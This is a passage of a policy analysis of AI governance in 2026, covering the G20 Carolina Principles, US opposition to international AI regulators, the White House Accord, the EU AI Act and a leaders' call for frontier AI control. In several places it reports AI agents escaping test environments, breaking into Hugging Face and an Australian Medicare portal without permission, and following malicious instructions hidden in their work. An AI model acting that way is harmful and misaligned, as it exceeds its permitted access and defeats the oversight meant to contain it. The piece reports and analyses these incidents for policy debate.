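The ministers used "trustworthy" throughout the statement and also mentioned fundamental freedoms, privacy and "human-centric" innovation. These terms have no fixed legal meaning in the texts, but a government can cite them when it defends a law on, say, privacy or discrimination.

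The reference to the earlier G20 AI Principles has more content, because those principles include safety, transparency and accountability. G20 leaders "reaffirmed" them at the Johannesburg summit in November 2025, which the United States boycotted, according to Digital Policy Alert's *G20 Leaders adopted Declaration in South Africa Summit*. The ministers in Chapel Hill used a weaker verb, "acknowledge", and described the principles as part of the G20's previous work, but the United States agreed to this wording.

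Poorer members gained recognition of "different levels of development" and of their wish to build their own technology. Canada had gone to Chapel Hill to argue for "public trust and safety". The principles aim to build trust, mainly through education and training, but contain nothing on frontier safety.

Henna Virkkunen, a vice-president of the European Commission, told Bloomberg after the meeting that governments should work together on threats such as the recent attacks by rogue AI models. Her remark suggests that the EU did not consider the texts sufficient.

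### What the texts leave out

Ministers in Chapel Hill did not identify frontier models as a separate class. The table compares five subjects from the debate on frontier safety with the nearest wording in the three texts.

| Missing subject | Nearest wording | What the wording concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier models as a class | "secure and trustworthy AI models" | Access to AI models in general |
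| Catastrophic risk | "protecting our peoples from risks" | Unspecified risks from any technology |
| Safety testing before release | "real-world testing environments" | Proving that a product works and bringing it to market |
| Reporting of AI incidents | "real-time disruption monitoring" | Interruptions to supply chains |
| A duty to slow down or stop | "opportunity cost of delayed or forgone adoption" | The price of going slowly |

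The omission of severe risk reflects either a choice about priorities or a lack of consensus on anything stronger. Some of the trade and science ministers may have thought the subject didn't belong in a text about growth, but they met after the break-in at Hugging Face, and Hassabis had raised safety tests with them directly. The Bletchley Declaration of 2023, which the United States and China supported, had warned of catastrophic harm from frontier models.

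### Would a law on frontier safety tests be consistent with the principles?

Suppose a G20 member passes a law for AI models trained with more than a set amount of computation. Before releasing such a model, the developer must test whether it can break out of a closed computing environment and whether it can carry out serious cyberattacks. A new national agency reviews the results and can block the release.

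The principles start with existing sector regulators, where appropriate. A medical regulator can assess a model that reads X-rays, and a financial regulator can assess one that approves loans, but neither is responsible for checking whether a general-purpose model will escape from a test. Hacking laws may punish a break-in, but they do not require developers to look for the danger beforehand. A law that did would therefore fill the kind of gap for which the principles allow new regulation.

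A testing requirement that also repeated existing duties on privacy or consumer protection would conflict with the aim of avoiding duplication. One that set a result, such as no escapes in a given series of tests, would fit the preference for performance-based standards better than one that told engineers how to build their models. The government would also have to consider what people lose while they wait for the release. This opportunity cost is one factor among others and does not give developers a veto, so the government could reasonably decide that a three-week delay for testing was worth it if the danger was serious.

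Opponents could still argue that laws on cybersecurity and product liability already cover the danger "adequately". The G20 has no court or committee to settle that dispute, so each government decides for itself. The law and its new agency would be consistent with the principles.

Members can use a similar argument to defend AI laws they passed before September. The European Union can say that its AI Act is one of the "existing legal frameworks" on which governments should rely. The United States can answer that the same part of the text also includes the aim of revising rules that no longer suit the technology.

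An international regulator would fit the principles less well. They favour "voluntary international cooperation" and national sovereignty, and a foreign inspector with power to block a release would conflict with both. National agencies could, however, agree to use the same tests and accept one another's results. This would be consistent with the principles' sentence on sovereignty if each agency kept the final decision on releases in its own country.

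### How a text without legal force can still matter

The ministers' wording commits them to little. All 24 Carolina Principles follow the words "We aim to". The firmer "we will" is rarer in the other texts, where ministers used it for things such as bringing AI into public services and training workers. They set no deadline for any of this and assigned nobody to check progress.

Soft law gains influence as later texts repeat and quote it. Stal's *AI and the G20* notes that the G20 based its AI Principles on OECD guidelines. Ministers were still citing the principles in 2026. Officials drafting a new statement usually look for wording that governments have already accepted, so that they don't have to negotiate it again. A phrase can therefore last much longer than the government that proposed it. Britain, which will write the first drafts as G20 president in 2027, put the G20 statement on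 its government website two days after the meeting.

Governments can also cite the texts against each other. According to The Star, the Trump administration has used tariffs and other measures to press the European Union to relax its digital rules. It can now point out that the EU has accepted the importance of avoiding needless barriers to trade and innovation. The EU can reply that both sides also accepted the importance of national sovereignty. A company that opposes a new AI law can cite the wording on the opportunity cost of delay when it lobbies its national parliament, and the company's critics can cite the term "risk-based". The principles will probably have most influence in countries that have not yet settled their AI policy and have no strong wording of their own.

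### Do G20 members keep their promises?

The G20 Research Group in Toronto examines whether members act on selected commitments after each summit. It gives each member +1 for full compliance, 0 for partial compliance and −1 for none. To turn the average into a percentage, the researchers in effect add one and divide by two, so a commitment scores 50% if every member partly complies and 0% if no member complies at all.

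The best evidence on whether G20 members keep their commitments on AI comes from the 2023 New Delhi summit, where leaders promised to "promote international cooperation and further discussions on international governance for AI". The G20 Research Group's *2023 G20 New Delhi Summit Interim Compliance Report* (2024) found that Argentina and Mexico had complied only partly. Two months later, the group's *2023 G20 New Delhi Summit Final Compliance Report* (2024) found that all 20 members it assessed had complied fully, including the United States and China.

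Members complied less with a more specific digital commitment, on the transparency of online platforms, which leaders made at their 2024 summit in Rio de Janeiro. The G20 Research Group first scored the United States as non-compliant, then raised it to partial compliance in the final assessment. Mexico was the only member still scored as non-compliant (−1). For comparison, Saudi Gazette reported the group's average compliance scores for all 17 summits from 2008 to 2022 and its results for the 2022 Bali summit.

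| Commitments assessed | Interim score | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| AI cooperation and discussions, New Delhi 2023 | 95% | 100% |
| Transparency of digital platforms, Rio de Janeiro 2024 | 55% | 79% |
| Bali summit, 2022 | 75% | 79% |
| Average of 17 summits, 2008–2022 | – | 71% |

On these figures, the AI and digital commitments did better than the long-run average. In the G7, the average score for 22 digital, AI and quantum commitments was slightly lower than for commitments as a whole, at 74% against 78%. These averages appear in *G7 France*, a volume published for the Evian summit, which credits the scores to the G7 Research Group. There is no good evidence that governments are especially bad at keeping promises about AI.

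A high score can mean only that a promise was easy to keep. A government could satisfy the New Delhi commitment by supporting talks on AI, even if the talks achieved nothing. The scores also do not show whether a government acted because of its promise. Most of the Carolina Principles would pose the same problem. Nearly every G20 member already pays for basic research, for example, so researchers could record full compliance with that aim without finding any change in policy.

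The G20 was also less ambitious in 2026 than in New Delhi in 2023, when its leaders promised to promote discussions on the international governance of AI. The 2026 ministers agreed only on "allowing" members to take part in international discussions.

### What is before the leaders in Miami

The leaders meet on 14 and 15 December at Trump National Doral, a resort owned by President Trump's family. The Star reported in September that they would consider the Carolina Principles for formal adoption. Their endorsement would raise the text from an agreement among ministers to one among heads of government and make it harder for later G20 presidencies to drop, but it would not make the principles binding. Leaders could instead "welcome" or "note" the principles, weaker verbs that diplomats use when some members have doubts.

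The United States has cut down the wider agenda. *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'* (Patrick, 2026) cited two unnamed delegation members who attended talks in late June on the leaders' declaration. They said American negotiators wanted to remove language on poverty reduction, the energy transition and gender, and to concentrate on immigration, transnational crime, terrorism, foreign investment and "fair trade". One of them said the hosts treated the summit as a "pretty backdrop" for a photograph of Trump with the Chinese president, Xi Jinping. These are anonymous accounts from people who disliked the American position, and the White House and State Department did not immediately respond to them. But the Global Summitry Project's *G20 Miami 2026, Pre-Summit Discussion* also found that the administration had reduced the forum to a narrow economic purpose.

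AI remains a subject of economic policy at the G20, although it is not among the five subjects that the delegates listed. The Stimson Center's *G20 2026* quotes the presidency's priorities as fewer regulatory burdens, affordable energy, and "pioneering new technologies and innovations". Global Governance Media's *G20 USA* (2026), a collection of articles by leaders and analysts for the summit, has a theme of "supporting super intelligence", the American administration's official name for all AI. Xi's article in it calls for "just, equitable" governance of AI. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, wrote about AI and the agenda for 2027. At least two leaders are therefore still paying attention to the governance of AI. But the ministers supplied no text on frontier safety, so any line about it in the declaration would have to come from the sherpas or the leaders themselves.

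Countries still disagree over the guest list. The Rio Times' *US Drops South Africa From G20 Invites* (2026) reported at the end of October that the United States had left South Africa off its list for Miami and included Poland. The German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, had called for South Africa's inclusion. South Africa's ambassador in Washington, Roelf Meyer, replied that his country had moved on and was already talking to Britain about 2027, according to Daily Maverick's *SA Has Moved On From Trump's G20 Summit Snub* (2026). There is also tension among the invited countries. When foreign ministers met in Atlanta on 30 October, the hosts dropped the group photograph because European representatives would not pose with Russia's Sergei Lavrov, according to Sunny K S's *Who Gets a Seat at the G20?* (2026).

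In the week before the summit, the leaders still had no agreed declaration. The sherpas had planned their last meeting for 10 to 12 December, according to Sputnik's *Russia to Attend Final G20 Sherpa Meeting in US* (2026). On 9 December, Vesti.ru's *Шерпа России в G20 надеется на согласование итогового заявления саммита в Майами* reported that Russia's sherpa, Denis Agafonov, hoped for a joint statement and thought failure would send a very bad signal. If the talks fail, the United States could publish a summary in its own name as chair. The Carolina Principles would then remain a text that ministers endorsed in September and that each government may apply as it sees fit.

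## Why does the United States reject international AI regulators, and what does it do instead?

The Trump administration wants the United States to keep control of decisions about American AI developers. Its officials and advisers argue that early rules would slow growth, that the leading country in AI should not restrict itself, that existing agencies know their fields best, and that AI policymakers should be accountable to national voters. Instead of a regulator, the United States relies on voluntary tests by a federal centre, direct talks with China, and safety promises from six companies, which face no set penalty for breaking them.

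### The case in the administration's words

In Chapel Hill, Kratsios credited American progress in AI to "flexible policy frameworks" that encourage private investment, according to *Trump's AI team fractures over strategy against G20 backdrop* (Curi, 2026). Trump told the UN General Assembly on 22 September that the United States "rejects" global regulation of AI, citing economic growth and national advantage. "We're leading now over China by a lot," he said, according to ABC News, and he intended to keep that lead.

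David Sacks gave the most detailed defence of this view, in a video address to the G20 ministers. Sacks used to run AI policy at the White House but now advises Trump from outside government and does not set policy. He told the ministers that the United States would oppose an "FDA for AI", an agency that would have to approve AI models before their release, as the FDA does with American medicines. The administration does accept some regulation. Sacks was open to audits and to rules requiring companies to disclose more, according to IANS's *US rejects ‘FDA for AI’ at G20* (2026), and Kratsios had told G7 technology ministers in Montréal that the benefits of AI "will not be fully realized by complete de-regulation", Fox News reported.

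### Would early rules slow growth?

Sacks's main argument was that an approval process would be too slow for AI. New medicines and aircraft can take years to win approval, he said, while AI companies release new models every two months. At that pace, a developer would release about a dozen newer models during a two-year review. Early rules can also target the wrong danger. A safety law written for the chatbots of 2023 might have focused on offensive answers and failed to cover agents that break into other companies' computers.

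He added that the founders of Meta and Google might never have got their products through an approval process in Washington. He preferred to regulate products after they had succeeded and people understood their effects better.

The point about young founders is weak for frontier AI. Two students cannot afford to train a frontier model, and a law could exempt anyone using less than a set amount of computing power. Waiting for a product to succeed before regulating it is also risky when the danger appears during development. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI have all disclosed tests in which their models reached beyond the test environment (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The New York Times reported that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about its models' cybersecurity months before the Hugging Face break-in (cited in Duball, *White House, major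 AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Executives had wanted faster testing, and it went ahead without adequate security checks.

How much a rule requiring AI models to be tested before release would slow growth is mostly a matter of judgement. Approval rules have sometimes prevented terrible harm. In the early 1960s an FDA reviewer kept thalidomide off the American market while it caused severe birth defects in thousands of children elsewhere. Since 2023 China has made companies register many public generative AI services before launch, and its leading developers are still only months behind the American ones. That suggests a check before release need not stop progress, but the Chinese process is largely about political content, so it is a poor guide to how much testing for loss of control would slow developers.

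### Should the leading country bind itself?

Trump describes AI as a race between the United States and China with no "second place". He was reluctant to agree much with China on AI, saying, "I didn't want to do anything, because we're leading" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

A more careful version of this argument is that an international limit puts a country that complies at a disadvantage to one that cheats. If the United States held its developers back and China secretly did not, the Americans could lose both their lead and their influence over how other countries use AI. A lead also gives American companies time to test their models before a rival catches up. Vivek Chilukuri of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research group, told Reuters that capable Chinese open-weight models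 had made the administration more anxious to keep other countries using American technology (Reuters, published by Geo News as *US urges hands-off approach to AI regulation at G20 tech meeting*, 2026).

However, Trump did not address how the size of the lead affects this argument. If the United States leads "by a lot", it can spend a few more weeks testing each model without losing its lead. If the lead is small, American safety soon also depends on how Chinese developers behave, which American policy alone cannot control. A limit that bound both countries could also preserve the lead. If the United States were six months ahead and both sides stopped for three months, it would still be about six months ahead afterwards, unless China used the time to copy American methods.

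Being ahead in AI does not protect a country from its own models either. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were American. That is a documented fact, while predictions about whether China would keep an agreement are judgements that depend heavily on whether inspectors could detect cheating.

### Do existing agencies have it covered?

Kratsios told the New Delhi summit that he favoured regulating AI sector by sector, according to MeriTalk. Sacks told the G20 that American law already covers fraud, discrimination, privacy, defective products, copyright and sexual images shared without consent. This is a good argument for most uses of AI. A medical regulator already employs people who can recognise a dangerous misdiagnosis. A new AI agency would have to hire its own doctors, bankers and aircraft engineers, and might contradict existing regulators.

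The argument is weaker for a general-purpose model still in the laboratory, because it falls outside every sector. Financial supervisors already face this problem. At the start of September the chair of the Financial Stability Board told G20 finance ministers that cyberattacks using AI were the most immediate threat to financial stability, Stan reported. Banking supervisors can tell banks to strengthen their defences but have no authority over the companies that train the models.

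Sacks also argued that security laws would punish careless companies. Safety advocates answer that those laws apply only after the damage is done, according to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026). They might not apply even then. Duball reports that OpenAI faces a class action in San Francisco over the Hugging Face incident, under California's law against computer fraud. The plaintiffs say it is no defense that OpenAI's agents acted on their own. Anthropic, preparing to sell shares to the public, warned investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" and said it was unclear which laws might apply to harm from its chatbots. Such a warning from a leading developer is good evidence that existing law has gaps, or at least that its scope is uncertain.

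### Should AI policy answer to national voters?

The strongest form of the US objection is about accountability. An international inspector who blocked an American model could put people out of work or keep a useful tool out of hospitals, and American voters, who can remove a president, could not remove that inspector. The United States also has reason to expect defeats in a global body, like the one it suffered in February over the UN's scientific panel on AI.

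But American politicians would decide whether to join an international regulator. Under the US Constitution, a treaty needs the approval of two-thirds of the senators voting. People outside the United States also bear some of the risk from American models but have no vote in American elections.

American voters do not seem content with the present arrangement. In a Reuters/Ipsos survey cited by The News International, three-quarters of Americans said AI companies had not done enough to prevent major harm. That is evidence that Americans want more safety, but not that they want an international regulator. A survey cannot settle how much say foreigners should have over an American company that might harm them, because that is a question of political principle.

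### The White House Accord

The administration's goals at the G20 also largely matched those of the biggest AI companies, nearly all of which are American, as Reuters pointed out in the Geo News article. The companies more directly influenced the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments dated 29 September. Zuckerberg came up with the idea and circulated the draft, according to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026), which drew on reporting by Semafor and Politico. He had discussed it with Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, at a state dinner for Xi the week before. Huang helped persuade the other executives before they met Trump for lunch.

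Trump signed the Accord with six executives: Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Zuckerberg of Meta, Huang of Nvidia, Musk for SpaceX and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the lunch, but their companies did not sign. Mascellino describes four layers of protection that a company should set up:

1. Controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during both training and deployment. These cover cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and should keep models from hacking or entering computer systems in unintended ways.
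2. A team inside the company that checks whether the controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from the staff and the auditors and makes sure the company acts on them.

The controls apply during training, so the Accord covers the period before release that the Carolina Principles largely neglect. But none of the four points sets a level of danger at which a company must stop. As written, the Accord is therefore weaker than the Seoul commitments of 2024, which included a condition for stopping. According to Rugaber and colleagues, the companies were already taking some of the steps or had promised to.

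Trump called the Accord "morally binding", meaning that he expects the companies to keep their word but cannot legally compel them to. He also called it "almost like a constitution", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump, tech moguls, release AI deal following White House luncheon*, though citizens can ask a court to enforce a constitution, which they cannot do with the Accord. He told reporters that the complexity of frontier models would make them very hard for outsiders to inspect, and that the companies understood they had to police themselves. If he is right about the difficulty, the outside auditors whom the companies have promised to hire will face it too.

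The signatories accepted that it might "make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" over time. Amodei said after the meeting that people were still discussing how to deal with the risks.

### The deadlines

The September text contained no dates. The White House announced some on 3 December, after its AI task force had met the six companies. The administration calls this group the Super Intelligence Force, and its chair is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. These are the commitments that Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists for each company:

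| What each company promised | Due by |
|---|---|
| A team of its own staff to watch over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| A contract with an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| A public plan, with dates, for technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Minimum standards that the controls must meet | 31 January 2027 |
| A meeting at which independent directors check compliance (an aim only) | 31 January 2027 |

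Anyone will be able to see whether a company has announced its plan on time, but it will be harder to tell whether the controls work. Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The companies have also promised to hire them a month before the minimum standards are due, so an auditor could start work without a settled standard to apply.

The Accord does not define who counts as independent. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that a company could therefore hire the same firm that designed its controls, or ask for an audit so narrow that it misses the main danger. Avani Desai runs a firm that sells AI audits, so she has a commercial interest in stricter requirements, but financial auditing had the same problem with independence. After the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, Congress barred accounting firms from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they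 audited and created a board to oversee auditors. The Accord has no equivalent of either measure.

### What happens if a company breaks the Accord?

If an auditor finds that a company's controls would not stop an agent from escaping a test, the auditor reports this to the board committee, which should make sure staff fix the problem. If the committee lets the company carry on without fixing it, the Accord imposes no fine or ban on release.

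The government could still use other powers. Trump said that the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA would deal with people who use frontier models for harm, but a company can neglect its own controls without breaking a criminal law. The Federal Trade Commission, which Duball notes was missing from Trump's list, can act against companies that deceive consumers. A company that falsely advertised a clean audit might face a case over the false claim, though not over its weak controls. Investors could also sue over misleading statements. The president could press a company privately or threaten to withhold government contracts, but he would have to be willing to confront firms whose growth he has promised not to stifle.

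Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from California, welcomed the independent auditors but wanted them to report to a federal agency rather than to company leaders, according to The News International. This modest change would not require an agency to approve every model, but the government would at least learn when a company had ignored a serious warning.

### What CAISI does

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, is the closest thing the federal government has to a frontier AI testing agency. It tests models, in some cases before release, by agreement with their developers. It focuses on national security risks, such as models helping people carry out cyberattacks or build biological weapons. Developers can decline to take part, and CAISI cannot block a release.

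The centre also evaluates foreign models, and in September 2025 it published tests of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. Agents based on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as those based on leading American models to follow malicious instructions hidden in their work. When Lutnick renamed the centre in June 2025, he also tasked it with guarding against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. CAISI therefore both provides technical evidence about AI's dangers and advocates for American companies, which may make other governments slower to trust its results.

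None of the Accord's four points gives CAISI a role in the audits. But in September the administration was considering stronger measures. According to Curi, the White House had finished a framework for reviewing some frontier models before deployment but had not published it. Officials were also debating a private watchdog like the one Hassabis had proposed, though Sacks opposed any new regulator. Curi described a struggle between the Commerce Department and Kratsios's office for influence over AI policy, but a White House spokesperson dismissed this as "fake news".

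### How far does federal policy displace state law?

Federal law overrides conflicting state law, but a voluntary accord does not, so California can still regulate the developers based there. The News International reported that in September California became the first state to pass a law on audit standards. An auditor could therefore check a company against both a state requirement and the company's own voluntary commitments.

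The administration has tried to limit state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In an executive order that December, Trump told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold broadband funding from some states. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the administration needs a court to strike the law down or Congress to override it. The national AI framework from the White House (2026) was still a proposal in July 2026.

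Congress had not broken the deadlock by the end of September. According to Duball, Speaker Johnson said that a House task force's earlier proposals were obsolete because of technological change and a lack of consensus. State legislatures have continued to act, though mostly on narrower subjects such as chatbots and automated decisions. Federal policy has therefore put pressure on the states but displaced few of their laws. Even so, the threat of a lawsuit or lost funding may deter some states from passing new laws.

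### The talks with China

During Xi's visit to Washington in late September, he and Trump agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported that, according to the White House, they also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) adds that Beijing did not immediately comment, and that Xi was more cautious in tone than Trump, stressing that AI must develop under human control.

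The Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, outlined a broader dialogue with China in a speech on 10 November. He expected the two governments to compare how they test advanced models before release and to discuss how to keep human judgement in command, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The dialogue was due to advance when Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 18 and 19 November, their third meeting of the year. Bessent warned that the two countries' interests "will not always coincide". *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the plan included no commitment to slow development.

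The day before the Shenzhen meeting, public statements had still not explained who would staff the channel, how serious an incident had to be before a government should report it, or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The United States and the Soviet Union settled such details for nuclear weapons. In 1987 they agreed that each would open a nuclear risk reduction centre in its own capital, and a 1988 agreement required them to announce launches of intercontinental and submarine-launched ballistic missiles in advance. An AI channel without similar rules could still help in a crisis, but each government would be free to keep quiet about an embarrassing accident.

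The United States has several likely reasons for preferring bilateral talks with China to the G20. The two countries have most of the leading frontier developers, so an agreement between them would cover most of the immediate danger. Two governments can exchange sensitive information more easily than twenty, and they do not need Russia or the European Union to approve the wording. Bilateral talks also create no staff or budget that might later grow into a regulator, and either president can end them. Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami, where their private conversation on AI may matter more than the summit's declaration.

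The disadvantage of a warning line between Washington and Beijing is that it leaves out other countries, even when they are the victims. In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the Australian government did not hear about it until September, according to Information Age.

### Is the American position consistent?

The United States opposes new international bodies while asking its own companies for controls and audits. These positions are compatible in themselves, because an auditor who reports to a company's board has far less power than a regulator who can block a release. Sacks had said before the Accord that he was open to audits. Kat Duffy of the Council on Foreign Relations, a research organisation, told The News International that the administration seemed to be listening to people's concerns while still believing that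 regulation inhibits innovation.

The administration also objects to giving an international body power over AI developers because other countries would have a say in how that power was used. It is willing to use such power itself, as it showed in June when it ordered Anthropic to restrict two frontier models.

The United States went to Chapel Hill planning to press other G20 members not to set up new AI regulators. This plan is hard to reconcile with its argument about sovereignty. If AI policy should be accountable to national voters, Indian or Canadian voters should be as free to choose a new regulator as American voters are to reject one. The US arguments about growth and existing agencies could still justify advising other countries against new regulators.

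The Accord also weakens the claim that existing laws are enough. If they already required adequate controls on frontier models, the president would have had little reason to ask six companies to promise them. Sacks could reasonably answer that voluntary promises fill gaps in the law better than a new agency would, because companies can adapt them as the technology changes, but he would then be conceding that the gaps exist.

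The United States could offer the Accord to other governments in Miami while still rejecting international regulators. Each G20 member could ask its own developers to hire outside auditors and decide for itself whether to make the audits compulsory. Chinese developers would be the most important addition, since none has signed the Accord.

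## What do China, Europe, the UN and other governments want?

Most other governments want more international cooperation on frontier AI than the United States does, but they disagree about where it should happen. China wants standards to come mainly from the UN. The European Union relies on its own binding law. More than 20 leaders, mostly from small and middle-sized countries, have asked for mandatory safety tests and for talks on a new international institution. Many poorer countries care more about access to AI, and a voice in decisions about it, than about catastrophic risk. The two main joint texts of autumn 2026, the leaders' call of September and the Paris Call of November, contain no request for developers to slow down.

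### China

China joined the consensus in Chapel Hill, but Jiang Chenghua, the vice-minister who spoke there, asked for much more than the ministers agreed to. He wanted the UN to be the main channel for standards, and he called for countries to share AI research and technical experience while protecting intellectual property. Yicai reported that he described open source as part of AI's "genes" and as a way to narrow the gap between countries that have the technology and those that don't. He also cited Xi's call at the Shanghai conference in July for countries to align their AI strategies, rules and technical standards and soon agree on a global framework.

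China could hold these views and still join because the Carolina Principles are voluntary and do not rule out work at the UN. Some of the principles' aims also match Chinese policy. The government's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025, for example, is meant to spread AI through most of the economy, so China has little reason to object to a text about faster adoption.

The choice of forum affects who influences standards. In the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, only governments vote, with one vote each. Much of the current work on AI standards takes place in the international bodies ISO and IEC, where national standards organisations vote and company experts do much of the drafting. Jiang accepted a role for industry, so he and the Americans differ partly in emphasis. But a system centred on the UN would give more weight to China and the many developing countries it courts.

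Open source also serves Chinese interests. Leading Chinese developers publish open-weight models, which a government or company abroad can run on its own computers without an American supplier's permission. This appeals to countries that saw Anthropic shut down two models worldwide in June on Washington's orders. Open-weight models are harder to keep safe, because a developer cannot recall them once people have copied them and users can remove their safeguards. On whether to restrict them, China is closer to Meta, whose chief executive asked the G20 not to, than to those who want every frontier model to have an off switch.

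China has also proposed its own institution, the World AI Cooperation Organization. Premier Li Qiang announced the plan in Shanghai in July 2025, with that city as the likely headquarters. It was still a proposal when Xi promoted it at the Asia-Pacific summit in South Korea that November. The organisation would help countries develop AI together, narrow the gap between rich and poor countries, and coordinate rules and standards. The plan did not include power to license models, inspect laboratories or halt training, so Chinese authorities would go on regulating Chinese developers themselves. The organisation would mainly serve developing countries, as do the AI partnerships that China formed in July 2026.

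China has acknowledged the danger of losing control of AI. It signed the Bletchley Declaration, and a framework that its cybersecurity standards committee published in September 2025 lists loss of control among AI's risks. But its proposals for other countries are mostly about development and equal treatment, and it has not offered to let foreigners inspect its laboratories.

### The European Union's law

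The European Union already has a binding law that covers frontier models, while many other governments are still discussing one. Its AI Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based. Since August 2025, these companies have had to document how their models work and publish a summary of the training data.

Developers have heavier duties for models that pose a "systemic risk". A model normally falls into this group if training it took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), a measure of the amount of calculation. The developer must then test the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses. It must also reduce any serious risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents.

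The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model or appoint outside experts to do so, and order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

However, a developer does not need the Commission's approval before it releases a model, so the Act is not the "FDA for AI" that Sacks told the G20 the United States would oppose. The Act is also weaker before release than afterwards, because it exempts research, testing and development done before a product reaches the market. Yet the Commission expects developers of the riskiest models to manage the dangers throughout a model's life. Lawyers could dispute whether the exemption or this expectation applies to an agent that escapes during a test.

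Stan remarked that Europe arrived in Chapel Hill having already built what the United States was arguing against. The EU could still endorse the Carolina Principles, partly because its Act counts as an existing law, and partly because a ministerial statement cannot change the Act. Only the European Parliament and the member states' governments, acting together, can do that. The EU also shares some of the American concern about excessive rules. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the parts of the Act that deal with high-risk uses such as recruitment and credit scoring. Its signature in Chapel Hill therefore partly reflected agreement with the United States, but the EU was not retreating from regulating frontier models. Nineteen days later the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, signed a call for mandatory testing.

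### Do EU rules act as international rules?

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, coined the term "Brussels effect" for the way EU rules spread beyond Europe. A company that wants European customers has to follow EU rules, and it often follows them everywhere because running one version of a product costs less than running two.

Frontier models fit this pattern in part. Training one is so expensive that developers would rather not train a separate model for Europe. If a developer tests a model for dangerous biological knowledge to satisfy the Commission, the result applies equally to the same model in India or Brazil. The EU also has a voluntary code of practice that helps companies show they comply with the Act. Most of the large American developers signed it in 2025, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon, as did Mistral of France. xAI signed only the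 chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

But companies can also keep a product out of Europe. In 2024 Meta withheld from the EU a model that could handle images, blaming the unpredictability of European rules. If the Commission ordered a model off the European market, Americans and Chinese could still use it. The threat of such an order works on a developer that needs European revenue, but much less on one that sells mainly at home or uses its strongest model only internally.

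EU law has also spread through imitation. Brazil's Senate passed a bill in December 2024 that sorts AI systems by risk, much as the EU's Act does. A South Korean law in force since January 2026 sets safety duties for models trained with very large amounts of compute. These governments chose their own rules, so a company can't escape them by leaving Europe. The EU considerably influences how developers test and document the models they sell, but has little influence over whether a company elsewhere builds a dangerous model.

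### The leaders' call

On 21 September President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway launched an appeal for human control of frontier AI. It had 22 signatories from 20 countries and the European Commission, whose names appear in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026):

- from Europe, the leaders of Denmark, Estonia, Finland (both president and prime minister), Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway and Spain, and the president of the European Commission;
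- from elsewhere, leaders or ministers of Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates.

Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 signatory countries by the following day. The signatories included Australia, Canada, Germany, Turkey and the EU, all G20 members that had just accepted the Carolina Principles. South Africa, another G20 member, also signed, though the United States had shut it out of the year's meetings. The United States, China, India, Brazil, Japan and the United Kingdom were not among the first signatories. France was also absent, as Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* pointed out, even though it was about to convene the Security Council on the same subject.

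The signatories referred to AI systems that had recently got around testing safeguards and entered real-world systems without permission. They asked companies to adopt safety protocols with "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and to give qualified independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks. They asked governments to coordinate common standards, share reports of serious safety incidents and help every region get trusted evaluations. They also asked UN member states to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, make verification possible and bring states together when a model crosses a capability threshold.

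*Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026), a report from the news agency AFP in The Jakarta Post, described this as a demand for binding safety measures. The word "mandatory" supports that description, but the leaders did not say who would make the tests compulsory. They addressed the request to companies, which can commit to tests but cannot require them of their rivals. Each signatory could pass a law at home, and EU members already have one, but the appeal did not commit the signatories to legislate.

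They were even more cautious about the institution. To "explore" it means only to agree to talk about it, and they did not say that it should be a UN agency. If a developer found that its newest model could reliably break out of a closed computing environment, and that was one of the agreed thresholds, the institution could call governments to an urgent meeting, but under the appeal's wording it could not stop the developer from continuing.

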